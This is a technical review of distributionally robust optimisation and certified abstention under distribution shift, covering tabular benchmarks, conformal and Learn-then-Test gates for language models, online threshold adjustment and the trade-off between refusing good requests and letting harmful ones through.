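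The loss of accuracy varied widely between tasks. With the best tuned tree ensemble, accuracy fell by 34 percentage points when predicting students' answers at new schools, by 14 points when predicting public health insurance for people with a different disability status, and by only about 1 point when predicting income in new regions. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks on which well-tuned ordinary models lost or gained a statistically significant amount of accuracy, so these figures cannot be used to estimate how often a shift is harmless.

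The robust methods included χ² DRO, group DRO and CVaR-DRO. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over a fixed share of cases, taken from those with the highest losses. Minimising the average over the worst 20 per cent is the same as DRO with an ambiguity set in which no case can become more than five times as common. A smaller share corresponds to a larger ambiguity set. All of these methods trained neural networks.

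No robust method consistently beat the comparison models, which were an ordinary neural network and three kinds of tree ensemble. Robust methods could reduce the gap between baseline and target accuracy, but their baseline accuracy was lower. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean fewer errors. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores 90 per cent on the baseline and 80 per cent on the target, and a robust one scores 84 and 79 per cent. The robust classifier halves the gap from 10 points to 5 but makes more errors on both.

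Across all tasks and methods, target accuracy rose with baseline accuracy (correlation 0.81). Baseline accuracy and the change in the base rate together explained 99 per cent of the variance in target accuracy. The remaining 1 per cent can still leave room for robust training to make a useful difference. If target accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 points, for instance, the unexplained part would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is enough to decide between two good classifiers.

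Namkoong finds that baseline and target performance correlate only when covariate shifts dominate, and not under strong relation shifts. The two results may be compatible, because TableShift pools tasks of very different difficulty. An easy task tends to be easy on both the baseline and the target, which produces a correlation across tasks even if the best classifier on a task's baseline is not the best on its target. Namkoong's comparison is more relevant for choosing among classifiers on one task, and it means that high baseline accuracy does not guarantee a good choice when the relation is likely to change.

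TableShift also tested methods designed for base-rate shifts, including group DRO with the two class labels as groups. The accuracy gap was strongly related to the size of the base-rate shift, and these methods did not remove that relationship. Knowing which kind of shift is likely is therefore not always enough to choose a method that works.

### Average accuracy and the worst group

DRO is designed for the worst target distribution in a set rather than for average accuracy on one target, so a fair test should measure performance on the cases where an ordinary classifier does worst. CVaR-DRO also offers a guarantee for groups that nobody has listed. The average loss over the worst 20 per cent of cases (the CVaR) is at least as high as the average loss of any group that makes up 20 per cent or more of the data, so a low CVaR on the baseline distribution rules out a high average loss in any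 such group.

Comparisons of worst-group performance have not clearly favored DRO. In 2022, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt compared fair and robust methods with tree ensembles on eight data sets, using more than 340,000 configurations. They measured performance within sensitive subgroups, where robust methods ought to have an advantage, but tree ensembles trained without a robust objective still performed strongly in comparison. Namkoong also finds DRO unreliable when judged by performance in the worst state, although KL-DRO did improve that measure on the public-insurance task.

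*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) gives more recent figures for shifts in which the groups stay the same but their proportions change. The table shows average results on five tabular benchmarks for methods that do not use true group labels. Mean group accuracy weights every group equally, regardless of size.

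| Method | Mean group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 72.1% | 44.7% |
| XGBoost | 72.9% | 46.0% |
| CVaR-DRO | 69.1% | 45.6% |
| χ²-DRO | 70.0% | 47.8% |
| KL-DRO | 69.0% | 43.2% |

χ²-DRO gives some support to the defence of robust training. Compared with the ordinary network, it makes about 6 per cent fewer errors in the worst group, though about 8 per cent more errors in the average group. CVaR-DRO gains only about 1 point in the worst group and loses 3 in the mean, while XGBoost does better than CVaR-DRO on both measures without any robust objective. KL-DRO is worse than the ordinary network on both. Since all three DRO methods reweight existing cases, the differences between them show that the family of ambiguity sets alone does not settle whether the worst group benefits. Every method in the table still gets more than half of the worst group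 wrong on average.

### A robust method for tabular foundation models

Kim and colleagues obtained better results by adapting a tabular foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tables. The model takes labelled rows from a new table as context and predicts the label of another row without retraining. In TabPFN, the study's main model, the last step works like a weighted vote. Each context row gets an attention weight, and the predicted probability of a label is the total weight of the context rows with that label.

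This vote can be wrong when the context contains few rows from the same group as the case being classified. Kim and colleagues simulated a baseline in which two majority groups each made up 45 per cent of cases and two minority groups each made up 5 per cent. In the target, each group made up 25 per cent. TabPFN's mean group accuracy was about 66 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was about 31 per cent. For a typical minority case, 23 per cent of the attention weight went to context rows from its own group. The rest went to rows from groups in which the same attributes might indicate a different answer.

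The DR-TFM method trains a small network to reweight the context rows. For TabPFN, this updates only 8,320 parameters, or 0.016 per cent of the model. One version estimates groups of training rows by clustering the model's internal representations separately for each answer, then minimises the loss in the worst group. Another version builds its ambiguity set from predictions based on different subsets of the training data. It has one radius for how far inputs may move and another for how far the subsets' weights may be from equal.

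In the simulation, adapting with estimated groups raised the typical minority case's weight on its own group from 23 to 56 per cent. For majority cases, that weight fell from 97 to 64 per cent, so they depend more on rows from other groups. Across the five benchmarks, both versions of the adaptation had substantially higher average worst-group accuracy than the unadapted TabPFN and the other robust methods that don't use true group labels, while their mean group accuracy remained competitive. The version with estimated groups also improved average worst-group accuracy on four other foundation models.

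Kim and colleagues tested their own method, and the shift they simulated is exactly the kind that mixtures of groups describe. Even so, their design avoids one reason why robust training often has little effect on large networks, which is that these networks fit every training case. They split the training data into rows that serve as context and rows on which they measure the loss, so the model cannot reach a low loss just by copying the answer from the same row. They also change only a small part of the network, which limits how closely it can fit the data.

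### When the set describes the wrong shift

Some of DRO's failures occur because relation shifts, which change how answers depend on inputs, are common. An ambiguity set that allows only the input distribution to change cannot include a relation shift at any radius. A divergence ball on pairs of inputs and answers can include some, because it can make one answer more common among otherwise similar cases. But it allows such changes across all inputs, and training optimizes the classifier against the ones that raise its loss most.

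Suppose two states have similar residents but different rules on who may receive public insurance. Among people with a certain income, most are covered in the baseline state and few in the target state. A classifier trained in the baseline state has to change its predictions for that income range but can keep the rest. A KL ball large enough to include this change also includes changes that affect quite different people, and guarding against them can make the classifier less certain about everyone. Moving every prediction closer to 50 per cent will lower the worst-case loss, but the classifier may still give the wrong answer for that income range.

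Namkoong gives a real example of predicting public insurance, with Nebraska as the baseline and Louisiana as the target. The relation between income and insurance changed the most. DRO's performance depended heavily on which variables the ambiguity set allowed to shift, so part of the failure came from sets that treated all variables alike.

### Extra weight on wrong labels

A divergence ball gives extra weight to cases with high losses, whether the classifier handles their group badly or someone recorded the wrong answer.

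In the simulation with two majority and two minority groups, the minority share rises from 10 per cent in the baseline to 50 per cent in the target, so a KL ball needs a radius of about 0.51 to contain the target. If 5 per cent of the baseline cases have the wrong label, and the classifier has the same high loss on each of them and the same low loss on all other cases, the worst distribution within that radius can raise the share of wrong labels to about 38 per cent. CVaR-DRO with a limit of five times the original weight also covers the change in group sizes, and it can raise that share to 25 per cent.

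A larger radius raises these shares further, even though the designer may need it to cover the shift. With group DRO the problem is smaller if the wrong labels are spread evenly across the groups. If 5 per cent of the labels in every group are wrong, then 5 per cent are wrong in any mixture of the groups. But if most of the wrong labels are in one group, that group will have a high loss however good the classifier is, and group DRO will keep giving it more weight.

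*DORO* (2021) identifies overfitting to outliers as a weakness of DRO and changes the robust objective to prevent it. Applied to CVaR and χ² DRO on large modern data sets, the change improved performance and stability. One simple way to protect training from outliers is to ignore the small share of cases with the highest losses before calculating the worst-case weights. In the example, ignoring the top 5 per cent would remove the wrong labels if they had the highest losses. But the minority groups make up only 10 per cent of the data, and some of their cases may have equally high losses, so this could also remove cases that robust training was supposed to help with. Someone has to judge how much of the high loss is noise, because it can't be determined from the losses alone.

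*Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) finds that the way group DRO and two related methods train a model gives it some robustness to label noise. This can help on synthetic data with considerable noise and a strong spurious correlation, where a feature such as the background of a photograph predicts the answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. With noisy real data and pretrained models, though, the study finds no clear evidence that these methods perform better than ordinary training.

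### Tuning on cases that have not shifted

A method can also fail because the designer selects its radius on the wrong data. Researchers normally try several settings and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out baseline cases. For DRO this tends to favour a radius close to zero, because any protection that raises baseline error counts against a setting. The selected classifier may then be almost identical to an ordinary one, and a comparison on the target data will show no benefit from DRO.

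In the census-income test by Hu and colleagues, a designer choosing by baseline error would have kept the ordinary classifier, while one choosing by error under the worst mix of groups would have picked group-based DRO. This is consistent with Namkoong's conclusion that the validation method matters a lot.

It is hard to do better without information about the target, and *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* points out that data from the target are often unavailable during development. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), many robust methods choose the size of the set heuristically or even arbitrarily. Its own procedure holds out unusual parts of the training data to imitate a shift, which still assumes that the coming shift will resemble differences within the training data.

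Researchers can make the opposite mistake and tune the radius on data from the target distribution. The result shows how well DRO could do with a radius chosen in hindsight, and a designer who has to choose in advance should expect worse results. Comparisons between DRO and ordinary training are fair only if both are tuned with the same information, including any group labels in the validation data.

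### Cases in which DRO helped

DRO has helped most clearly when the shift changed the proportions of groups already in the training data. Namkoong similarly describes it as suited in practice to real shifts that can be described succinctly, such as differences between demographic groups.

One example is a service that suggests how to complete what a person is typing. If its suggestions are poor for a minority of users, some of them stop using it. The next training set then contains fewer examples of how they write, so ordinary training gives even less weight to their errors. The service gets worse for them, and more of them leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava, Namkoong and Liang (2018) used DRO to limit this effect. It kept the minority share under control and made performance more uniform over time, without needing records of which group each user belonged to. Here the future distribution depends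 on the classifier's own errors, so giving more weight to cases with high losses addresses the cause of the shift.

The evidence on images is divided. Accuracy dropped considerably on ImageNet V2, a second test set of new photographs for a well-known image-recognition benchmark. Namkoong concludes from this line of research that only larger training data provides robustness, and that changes to the training algorithm do not. However, on benchmarks with a known spurious correlation, group DRO has raised worst-group accuracy when combined with strong regularisation, and Kim and colleagues cite gains there from their own multi-source version of DRO. Those benchmarks specify which groups matter and test the classifier on each, whereas a new collection of photographs has no specified groups and may differ from the old one in many small ways at once.

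Wasserstein DRO can also reduce the loss, though not always by protecting against a shift. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) compares it with ordinary training as the probability of a shift rises from 0 to 25 per cent. On a standard test set, DRO reduced the squared loss by about 10 per cent without a shift and by about 5 per cent at the highest probability. The benefit without a shift suggests that the radius was reducing overfitting. On a perturbed test set, the reduction stayed between about 10 and 11 per cent as the probability rose, but the loss of both methods increased by around 40 per cent.

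## Do gates that can abstain keep their promised error rate when inputs shift?

Gates that can abstain often exceed their promised error rate when inputs shift. A classifier that makes more errors after a shift could still be useful if it abstained on the cases it would get wrong, and designers can certify a limit on the errors that remain. But the usual certificates assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out cases used to set the threshold. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested certified gates for language models under shift. Their two main systems exceeded a 10 per cent error limit in 3 to 6 of 27 tests while answering only about 33 to 60 per cent of cases. Robust calibration can extend a certificate to a chosen ambiguity set, but the gate then abstains more.

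### Two ways to certify a threshold

Conformal calibration starts from a misfit score (or nonconformity score), which is high when a label looks wrong for a case. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label. Suppose the designer has 999 held-out cases, computes the misfit of the correct label in each, and takes the 900th smallest value as the threshold. For a new case, the classifier returns a prediction set containing every label whose misfit does not exceed the threshold. If the new case comes from the same distribution, the misfit of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the other 999. The set therefore contains the correct label with at least 90 per cent probability. This guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, although its sets will be large.

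A gate can answer when the prediction set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise, but the promised coverage does not limit the error rate of those answers. If the sets miss the correct label in 100 of 1,000 cases and the gate answers 500, all 100 misses could be among those answers, which would make their error rate 20 per cent.

An upper confidence bound can limit the error rate among answered cases directly. Saeed and colleagues do this with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. They split the held-out cases in half, choose candidate thresholds on one half and order them from strict to permissive. On the other half, they count the errors among the cases each threshold would answer and compute an upper bound on the error rate at 90 per cent confidence. A threshold passes if its bound is below the limit. Testing stops at the first failure, and the gate uses the last threshold that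 passed. The procedure can select a threshold whose true error rate exceeds the limit only if the first such threshold in the order passes, which has a probability of at most 10 per cent.

Stricter error limits require more answered cases to pass. If a gate answers 100 held-out cases at a given threshold, the threshold passes a 10 per cent limit with up to 5 errors, but a 5 per cent limit with at most 1. Even with no errors, the gate must answer at least 22 cases to pass the 10 per cent limit and 45 to pass the 5 per cent limit.

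Both methods assume exchangeability, meaning that held-out and new cases could swap places without changing any probabilities. A shift can push the error rate above the promised level even if the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of case. Suppose a gate answers easy questions with an error rate of 2 per cent and hard ones with an error rate of 20 per cent. If 80 per cent of its answers are to easy questions, its overall error rate is 5.6 per cent. If 80 per cent are to hard questions instead, it is 16.4 per cent.

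### Calibrating for an ambiguity set

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta, Ali and Duchi, 2020) extended conformal calibration to f-divergence balls. A prediction set either contains the correct label or misses it, so the worst-case probability formula used for false accepts also gives a stricter baseline rate for misses. To keep a promised miss rate of 10 per cent within a KL radius of 0.144, the designer calibrates to a baseline miss rate of 1 per cent, and the threshold becomes the 990th smallest of the 999 misfits instead of the 900th.

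The earlier gate, with scores from N(0, 1) for harmless cases and N(2, 1) for harmful ones, shows the downside of this. If the misfit is the score x for the label "harmless" and 2 − x for "harmful", the correct label's misfit follows N(0, 1) in both groups. Ordinary calibration to a 10 per cent miss rate gives a threshold of 1.28. The gate abstains on cases that score between 0.72 and 1.28 because they receive both labels. In the last two columns of the table, each group's scores have moved 0.5 towards the other group.

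| KL radius | Baseline miss rate | Baseline abstention | Miss rate after the shift | Error among answers after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 14% | 22% | 27% |
| 0.021 | 5% | 31% | 13% | 22% |
| 0.084 | 2% | 50% | 6% | 17% |
| 0.144 | 1% | 62% | 3% | 14% |
| 0.367 | 0.1% | 86% | 0.5% | 8% |

This shift has a divergence of 0.125, so only the two largest balls contain it. The ball of radius 0.084 is too small to contain it, but the miss rate with it stays below the promised 10 per cent. The average baseline set grows from 1.14 labels to 1.86, out of a possible 2.

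The error rate among answers is above 10 per cent at every radius except the largest. A stricter threshold turns both correct and wrong single-label sets into two-label sets, so the remaining misses make up a larger share of the answers than of all cases. A designer who wants to limit errors among answers can centre the ambiguity set on the answered cases and use a confidence bound on their error rate. With a KL radius of 0.144, that bound has to be below 1 per cent instead of 10, which requires at least 230 answered cases without an error instead of 22.

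*Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses an ambiguity set in which every misfit may change by up to r and a share ε of cases may change arbitrarily. To calibrate for it, the designer raises the quantile level by ε and adds r to the threshold. In the example, r = 0.5 and ε = 0 give a threshold of 1.78. The gate then abstains on 38 per cent of baseline cases, compared with 58 per cent for the smallest KL ball that contains the same shift. Its miss rate after the shift is exactly 10 per cent. With ε at 2 per cent, abstention rises to 43 per cent. With ε at 10 per cent, the quantile level reaches 100 per cent, so every prediction set has to contain both labels.

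A Wasserstein ball instead limits the average change in the misfits. If this average is at most w, no more than a share w/r of cases can change by more than r, so the Lévy–Prokhorov calibration with ε = w/r also covers the Wasserstein ball. This calibration is somewhat too cautious, because the worst Wasserstein shift moves only the misfits just below the threshold. For w = 0.01, the exact worst case gives a threshold of about 1.65 and 31 per cent abstention. These radii apply to misfits. If changing an input by one unit can change its misfit by up to k, the designer has to multiply an input radius by k to get the misfit radius. For a neural network, k may be very large.

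### Committing only when the gain exceeds the radius

Robust optimisation can also lead to abstention without a separate error limit. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a rule that decides whether to treat a patient. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the patient's mean outcomes with and without treatment, where higher is better, and let the gain be τ = μ₁ − μ₀. Outcomes when the rule is used may differ from those in the data, for instance if a new version of a vaccine has replaced the one studied. The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius α around the pair of outcomes, whose distance adds the changes in both.

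If the rule commits to treatment, only the treated outcome matters. The worst distribution uses the whole radius to lower it, giving a mean of μ₁ − α. If the rule tosses a fair coin, each outcome counts for half, so the same radius lowers the mean by only α/2. Treatment is therefore better than the coin when

μ₁ − α > (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 − α/2, which simplifies to τ > α.

By the same argument, the rule withholds treatment when τ is below −α. A biased coin never does better than the best of the three choices (treating, withholding treatment or flipping a fair coin), because the worst-case mean changes linearly as the probability of treatment moves from 1/2 to either 0 or 1.

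Sawarni and colleagues relate the coin toss to abstention. In their setup, the reward for abstaining is the average of the two outcomes plus a bonus p, so the rule should abstain when the outcomes differ by less than 2p. With p = α/2, maximising this reward gives the same decisions as maximising the worst-case mean.

The number of patients who receive a definite decision depends on how the gains vary. Suppose the gains, measured for example in probability of recovery, follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The last column of the table shows how much of the benefit over tossing a coin for everyone remains if no shift occurs.

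| Radius α | Share of patients committed | Benefit kept without a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 62% | 88% |
| 0.10 | 32% | 61% |
| 0.15 | 13% | 32% |
| 0.20 | 5% | 14% |

The benefit falls more slowly than the committed share because the rule abstains first where the gains are smallest. If the gains were instead spread evenly between −0.2 and 0.2, the committed share would fall in a straight line, to 50 per cent at a radius of 0.1 and zero at 0.2.

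The derivation gives every patient a separate radius. If α instead limited the average change across all patients, and outcomes had no lower limit, the worst distribution could concentrate the whole change on a few committed patients. Committing even a small share would then lower the worst-case average outcome by the full α. The best rule would either commit for everyone or toss a coin for everyone, so it would not abstain selectively.

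The designer does not know the gains, and Sawarni and colleagues' algorithm avoids estimating each one. It uses half of the data to find the best policy and others that do nearly as well, and makes each of the others abstain wherever it disagrees with the best. It then uses the other half to choose among the resulting rules. The chosen rule can earn less reward than the best policy that always commits, but a bound on this shortfall shrinks roughly as 1/n, instead of the usual 1/√n. The bound is also proportional to 1/p, so it becomes weak at small radii. The paper's simulations concern safe improvement on an existing policy, so they do not test the rule under a shift in outcomes.

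### Certified language-model decisions in nine shifted environments

Saeed and colleagues tested two fine-tuned language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, that choose from a list of options and give each a probability. The baseline tasks were news topics, sentiment, yes-or-no questions and science questions. The nine shifted environments included bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets, exam questions, news with a distorted mix of topics, and baseline questions with reordered or reworded options. With three training runs, each model had 27 tests.

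None of the rules uses an ambiguity set or a radius, and Saeed and colleagues set every threshold without data from the nine environments. Most of the rules use labelled data from two other shifts (another set of science questions and an emotion-recognition task) as proxies for unknown future shifts. Both main systems also use a risk score that Saeed and colleagues trained to predict errors on baseline and proxy data. One system certifies a single threshold on the pooled data. The full system certifies separate baseline and proxy thresholds and normally uses the baseline one, but applies the stricter of the two to inputs that look unfamiliar.

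The table shows results at a 10 per cent limit, with the smaller model before the slash and the larger one after it.

| Rule | Data for the threshold | Share answered | Average error among answers | Tests over the limit, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability | Baseline and proxy, pooled | 43% / 56% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Single-label conformal sets | Baseline and proxy, pooled | 54% / 74% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |
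| Learned score, pooled system | Baseline and proxy, pooled | 38% / 56% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Learned score, full system | Baseline; the stricter of two for unfamiliar inputs | 33% / 60% | 5.2% / 6.2% | 4 / 6 |
| Learned score, stricter threshold for all | Baseline and proxy, separately | 33% / 53% | 5.8% / 3.8% | 3 / 2 |

The conformal gate's high error rates are unsurprising, since its promise applies to prediction sets, not answers. Comparing the highest probability with the learned score is more informative, because both thresholds passed the same certification. The two scores were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. But a threshold keeps its promised error rate after a shift only if a given score still indicates roughly the same chance of error. A probability of 0.9 may indicate a different error rate with 4 options than with 77, and the learned score takes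 the number of options into account.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs added almost no benefit. With the baseline threshold alone, the same score exceeded the limit in the same number of tests, 4 and 6. Applying the stricter of the two thresholds to every input gave the fewest violations. This rule resembles DRO over two known groups, but the test environments were not mixtures of baseline and proxy cases. Saeed and colleagues found the rule only after analysing the results, so they say it needs confirmation.

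At a 5 per cent limit, the full system had no violations on either model, but it answered none of the shifted cases with the smaller model and only 1.4 per cent with the larger one. A gate that answers nothing makes no errors, so the lack of violations doesn't show how well the gate recognises its mistakes. The certification half had only 400 baseline cases, and a threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2 to 3 per cent. In four of the six runs, no candidate threshold met this requirement. In another, the strictest candidate failed and ended the test, even though later ones would have passed. The pooled system had 700 cases for certification and answered 20 and 51 per cent of shifted cases, but it exceeded the limit in 4 and 7 tests.

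Some of the successes at the 10 per cent limit also come from answering nothing. In separate tests on streams of cases, using one training run, the pooled system answered no bank requests or financial tweets after the shift with either model. Abstaining was sensible there, because the smaller model was wrong 30 to 60 per cent of the time even on the 5 per cent of decisions it was most confident in. But environments where the system answers nothing cannot add violations, and they enter the average error as zeros.

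The 27 tests are not independent either, because each run uses the same calibration data for all nine environments. Five of the full system's six violations with the larger model came from a single run. The count also excludes a tenth environment, in which Saeed and colleagues removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. The full system abstained on only about 40 per cent of cases there.

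Saeed and colleagues also let the gate switch to the stricter threshold when a monitor detected a shift. On exam questions, this reduced the share of streams over the 10 per cent limit from 98 to 44 per cent with the smaller model and from 100 to 84 per cent with the larger one. On a set of requests that often matched none of the listed intents, the switch raised the smaller model's share from 20 to 38 per cent. Detection also depended on what the monitor measured. A test on the mix of predicted labels detected 95 to 99 per cent of full base-rate shifts, while monitors of confidence or input similarity detected at most 1 per cent.

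### Letting the threshold follow feedback

With online adjustment, the designer does not have to guess the shift in advance, but the gate has to make some errors before it can learn from them. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, propose ExAUL, an algorithm for language models that either answer or reply that they don't know. ExAUL needs feedback on whether each answer was right, such as a thumbs up or down, but it does not need the correct answer or any feedback on questions the model declined.

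ExAUL keeps a weight for each of 1,000 confidence thresholds. For each question, it draws a threshold at random according to the weights and answers if the model's confidence is at least that high. It then lowers the weights of thresholds that led to high losses. With a 10 per cent limit, a wrong answer counts as a loss of about 1, an abstention as about 0.1 and a correct answer as 0.

ExAUL can use one response to update many thresholds. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8, ExAUL can update every threshold up to 0.8, because each would have led to the same answer. If the model abstains at that confidence, every threshold above 0.8 would also have led to abstention. On 30,000 questions from a set of real search queries, with a limit of 20 per cent, ExAUL's error rate among answers was 18.1 per cent with GPT-5.4 and 19.9 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B. A similar algorithm that updated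 only the chosen threshold had error rates of 24.6 and 34.4 per cent, compared with 28.2 and 44.8 per cent for models that always answered.

ExAUL's guarantee covers any sequence of questions, even if an adversary picks them in response to its earlier decisions. It bounds the number of errors beyond the permitted share of answers, and this bound grows in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. For 30,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and 95 per cent confidence, the bound allows about 2,250 excess errors. If the gate answers every question under a 10 per cent limit, its error rate could be as high as about 17.5 per cent. With 3 million questions, its error rate could exceed the limit by only about 0.75 percentage points.

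Lee and colleagues plot the running error rate but do not count the errors between a shift and the algorithm's response. A simplified case with two thresholds gives a rough estimate. Suppose the gate answers every question at the low threshold and none at the high one. The model's error rate is 4 per cent for the first 15,000 questions and 20 per cent after that, and the limit on the gate's error rate is 10 per cent. With ExAUL's recommended settings for 30,000 questions and 1,000 thresholds, and if each update equals its expected value, the gate takes about 3,200 questions after the shift to become as likely to use the high threshold as the low one. By then it has made about 550 errors since the shift, twice as many as the limit allows for the number of questions it answered.

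The guarantee also applies to the whole stream, so a low error rate before a shift can offset a high one afterwards. A gate that answers 15,000 questions with 6 per cent errors and another 15,000 with 14 per cent errors meets a 10 per cent limit overall. Lee and colleagues found a similar effect in streams of 60,000 questions that mixed easier trivia questions with harder search queries, again with a 10 per cent limit. ExAUL's error rate was about 5 to 7 per cent on the trivia questions and 16 to 21 per cent on the search queries, whatever the mix. Its overall rate was 7 to 8.4 per cent when a fifth of the questions were search queries, and 11.1 to 13.8 per cent when four fifths were.

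Adjusting the threshold cannot make up for a poor confidence score. GPT-5.4 had the highest possible confidence score on 44.5 per cent of the search queries, and 14.8 per cent of those answers were wrong. No threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones when they share the same score, so an error limit below 14.8 per cent pushes ExAUL towards never answering. The few answers it still gives can have a high error rate, even though the number of excess errors remains small.

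Inaccurate feedback raised the error rate only moderately in the experiments. When Lee and colleagues reversed 20 per cent of the feedback at random, the error rate with GPT-5.4 on the search queries rose from 18.1 to 22.9 per cent, above the limit of 20. However, their feedback came immediately after every answer, from another language model that agreed with human judges about 92 per cent of the time. Real users often leave no rating, and when a gate filters harmful requests, feedback on a false accept may arrive only after the harm is done.

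## Does a larger radius lead to fewer incidents?

A larger radius usually lets fewer harmful cases through. Incidents can still become more common if more harmful cases arrive or if accepted ones do damage more often. The experiments that come closest to counting incidents simulate vehicles and robots that have to avoid collisions. Robust planners generally did better than ordinary ones, though they took longer or strayed further from the intended path. But most of these tests did not shift the conditions. In one that did, a robust planner failed in 8 to 86 per cent of runs until its designers added a second controller.

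### From false accepts to incidents

The expected number of incidents per day at a gate is

requests per day × harmful share × false-accept rate × chance of harm once accepted.

The radius affects the third factor. In the earlier example of the gate with normally distributed scores, a radius of r protects against a fall of up to r in the score of every harmful request. Suppose this gate receives 10,000 requests a day, 1 per cent of them harmful, and the score of every harmful request then falls by 1.

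| Radius | Good cases refused per day | Harmful cases accepted, no shift | Harmful cases accepted, shift of 1 | The same shift with 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 5 | 26 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 5,500 | 1.6 | 13 | 25 |
| 1 | 7,300 | 0.4 | 5 | 10 |

If one accepted harmful case in ten does damage, the ordinary gate allows 2.6 incidents a day after the shift and the gate with radius 1 allows 0.5. The larger radius prevents about 2.1 incidents a day but refuses about 3,750 more good cases, or roughly 1,800 for each incident prevented. If no shift occurs, it prevents fewer than 0.5 incidents a day and refuses about 8,200 more good cases for each incident prevented.

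This protection means refusing many more good cases when harmful requests are rare. When 10 per cent of requests were harmful, the gate refused 16 more good cases for every harmful case it stopped after the shift. At 1 per cent, it refused 179 more, because the same lower threshold applied to many more good cases and far fewer harmful ones.

The second half-unit of radius also stops fewer harmful cases than the first. After the shift, raising the radius from 0 to 0.5 stops 13 harmful cases a day, along with 146 good cases for each harmful one. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 stops fewer than 8 more harmful cases a day, along with 238 good cases for each.

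### When the harmful share doubles

The last column of the table adds a base-rate shift, in which the share of harmful cases rises from 1 to 2 per cent. The number of harmful cases accepted doubles at every radius. The gate with radius 1 then lets through 10 harmful cases a day, twice as many as the ordinary gate let through before either shift.

The certificate still holds, since the gate accepts no more than 5 per cent of harmful cases. But the ambiguity set is built around the distribution of harmful cases and doesn't limit how many arrive, so it cannot include a base-rate shift at any radius. A larger radius can offset the extra volume by lowering the threshold, but the certificate doesn't show how large a radius is needed.

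If the share of harmful cases doubles, a designer has to halve the false-accept limit, from 5 to 2.5 per cent, to keep accepted harm constant. This reduces the acceptance of good cases from 64 to 52 per cent with a radius of 0, and from 26 to 17 per cent with a radius of 1.

A KL ball around all traffic is a poor substitute, because a radius of 0.0039, which is enough to include the doubled share, also includes a distribution in which the ordinary gate accepts about 36 harmful cases a day instead of 5. The doubling alone raises the number only to 10.

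### When the other factors respond to the gate

The calculation assumes that the radius changes only one of the four factors, which may be wrong. For example, people whose requests the gate refuses may try again. Suppose each harmful user makes ten attempts after the shift, and every attempt has the same independent chance of success. The share of these users who succeed at least once is 95 per cent with a radius of 0, 74 per cent with 0.5 and 40 per cent with 1. Compared with a radius of 0, a radius of 1 cuts the false-accept rate per request by about four fifths, but it cuts the share of successful users by only a little more than half.

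The harmful cases that pass a strict gate may also be unusually dangerous, for instance because the people behind them prepared more carefully. If the chance of harm rises from 10 to 30 per cent at a radius of 1, the five accepted cases cause 1.5 incidents a day instead of 0.5. The cases could also be less dangerous than usual, since some requests may score low because they are too vague to be of much use.

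In some systems, such as power grids and transport networks, one incident can cause others. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Mitigation of Risk of Cascading Failures* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem. Its controller starts from a system that already has a minor failure, such as two vehicles in a convoy driving too close together. It limits the average severity of the worst outcomes for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball, so that the first failure does not worsen and other parts of the system stay safe. In such systems, halving the number of first failures need not halve the number of incidents, because some failures stay isolated and others lead to many more.

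### Collision tests that vary the radius

Hakobyan and Yang (2020), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Motion Control for Collision Avoidance Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, simulated a car and a quadrotor drone among randomly moving obstacles. Their controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. It has only a small sample of the obstacles' movements, and it must keep the safety risk within a limit for every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around that sample. This risk is the average distance by which the vehicle strays outside the safe region in the worst 5 per cent of outcomes.

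The table shows their estimates of the chance that the true risk stays within the limit at the least reliable time step.

| Radius | Car, 10 samples | Car, 100 samples | Drone, 10 samples | Drone, 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 26% | 60% | 54% | 69% |
| 0.00075 | 26% | 65% | 54% | 69% |
| 0.001 | 49% | 100% | 64% | 69% |
| 0.00125 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 100% |
| 0.0015 | – | – | 100% | 100% |

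Reliability rises abruptly as the radius grows. With 10 samples, the car's reliability jumps from 49 to 100 per cent when the radius grows by a quarter, but doesn't change when the radius grows from 0.0005 to 0.00075. The radius at which the jump occurs is less certain than the table suggests, because in a separate test with 10 samples, the car needed a radius of 0.0015 to meet the limit at every step.

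The cost keeps rising after reliability has reached its maximum. Hakobyan and Yang measure it as a penalty on departures from a reference path and on control effort. For the car, the cost rises by 47 per cent between radii of 0.0005 and 0.002. For the drone, a radius of 0.0015 is enough for full reliability, but the cost roughly doubles between 0.001 and 0.002 and almost triples between 0.002 and 0.003.

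These tests show that a radius can compensate for a small sample. They do not show how well it protects against a shift, because the obstacles' movements came from the same distribution as the samples. Collecting more data could partly serve the same purpose as the radius, because the car needed a smaller radius with 100 samples than with 10. Reliability in this sense is also not a collision rate, because a vehicle can exceed the risk limit without hitting anything, and a limit on average severity still allows some collisions.

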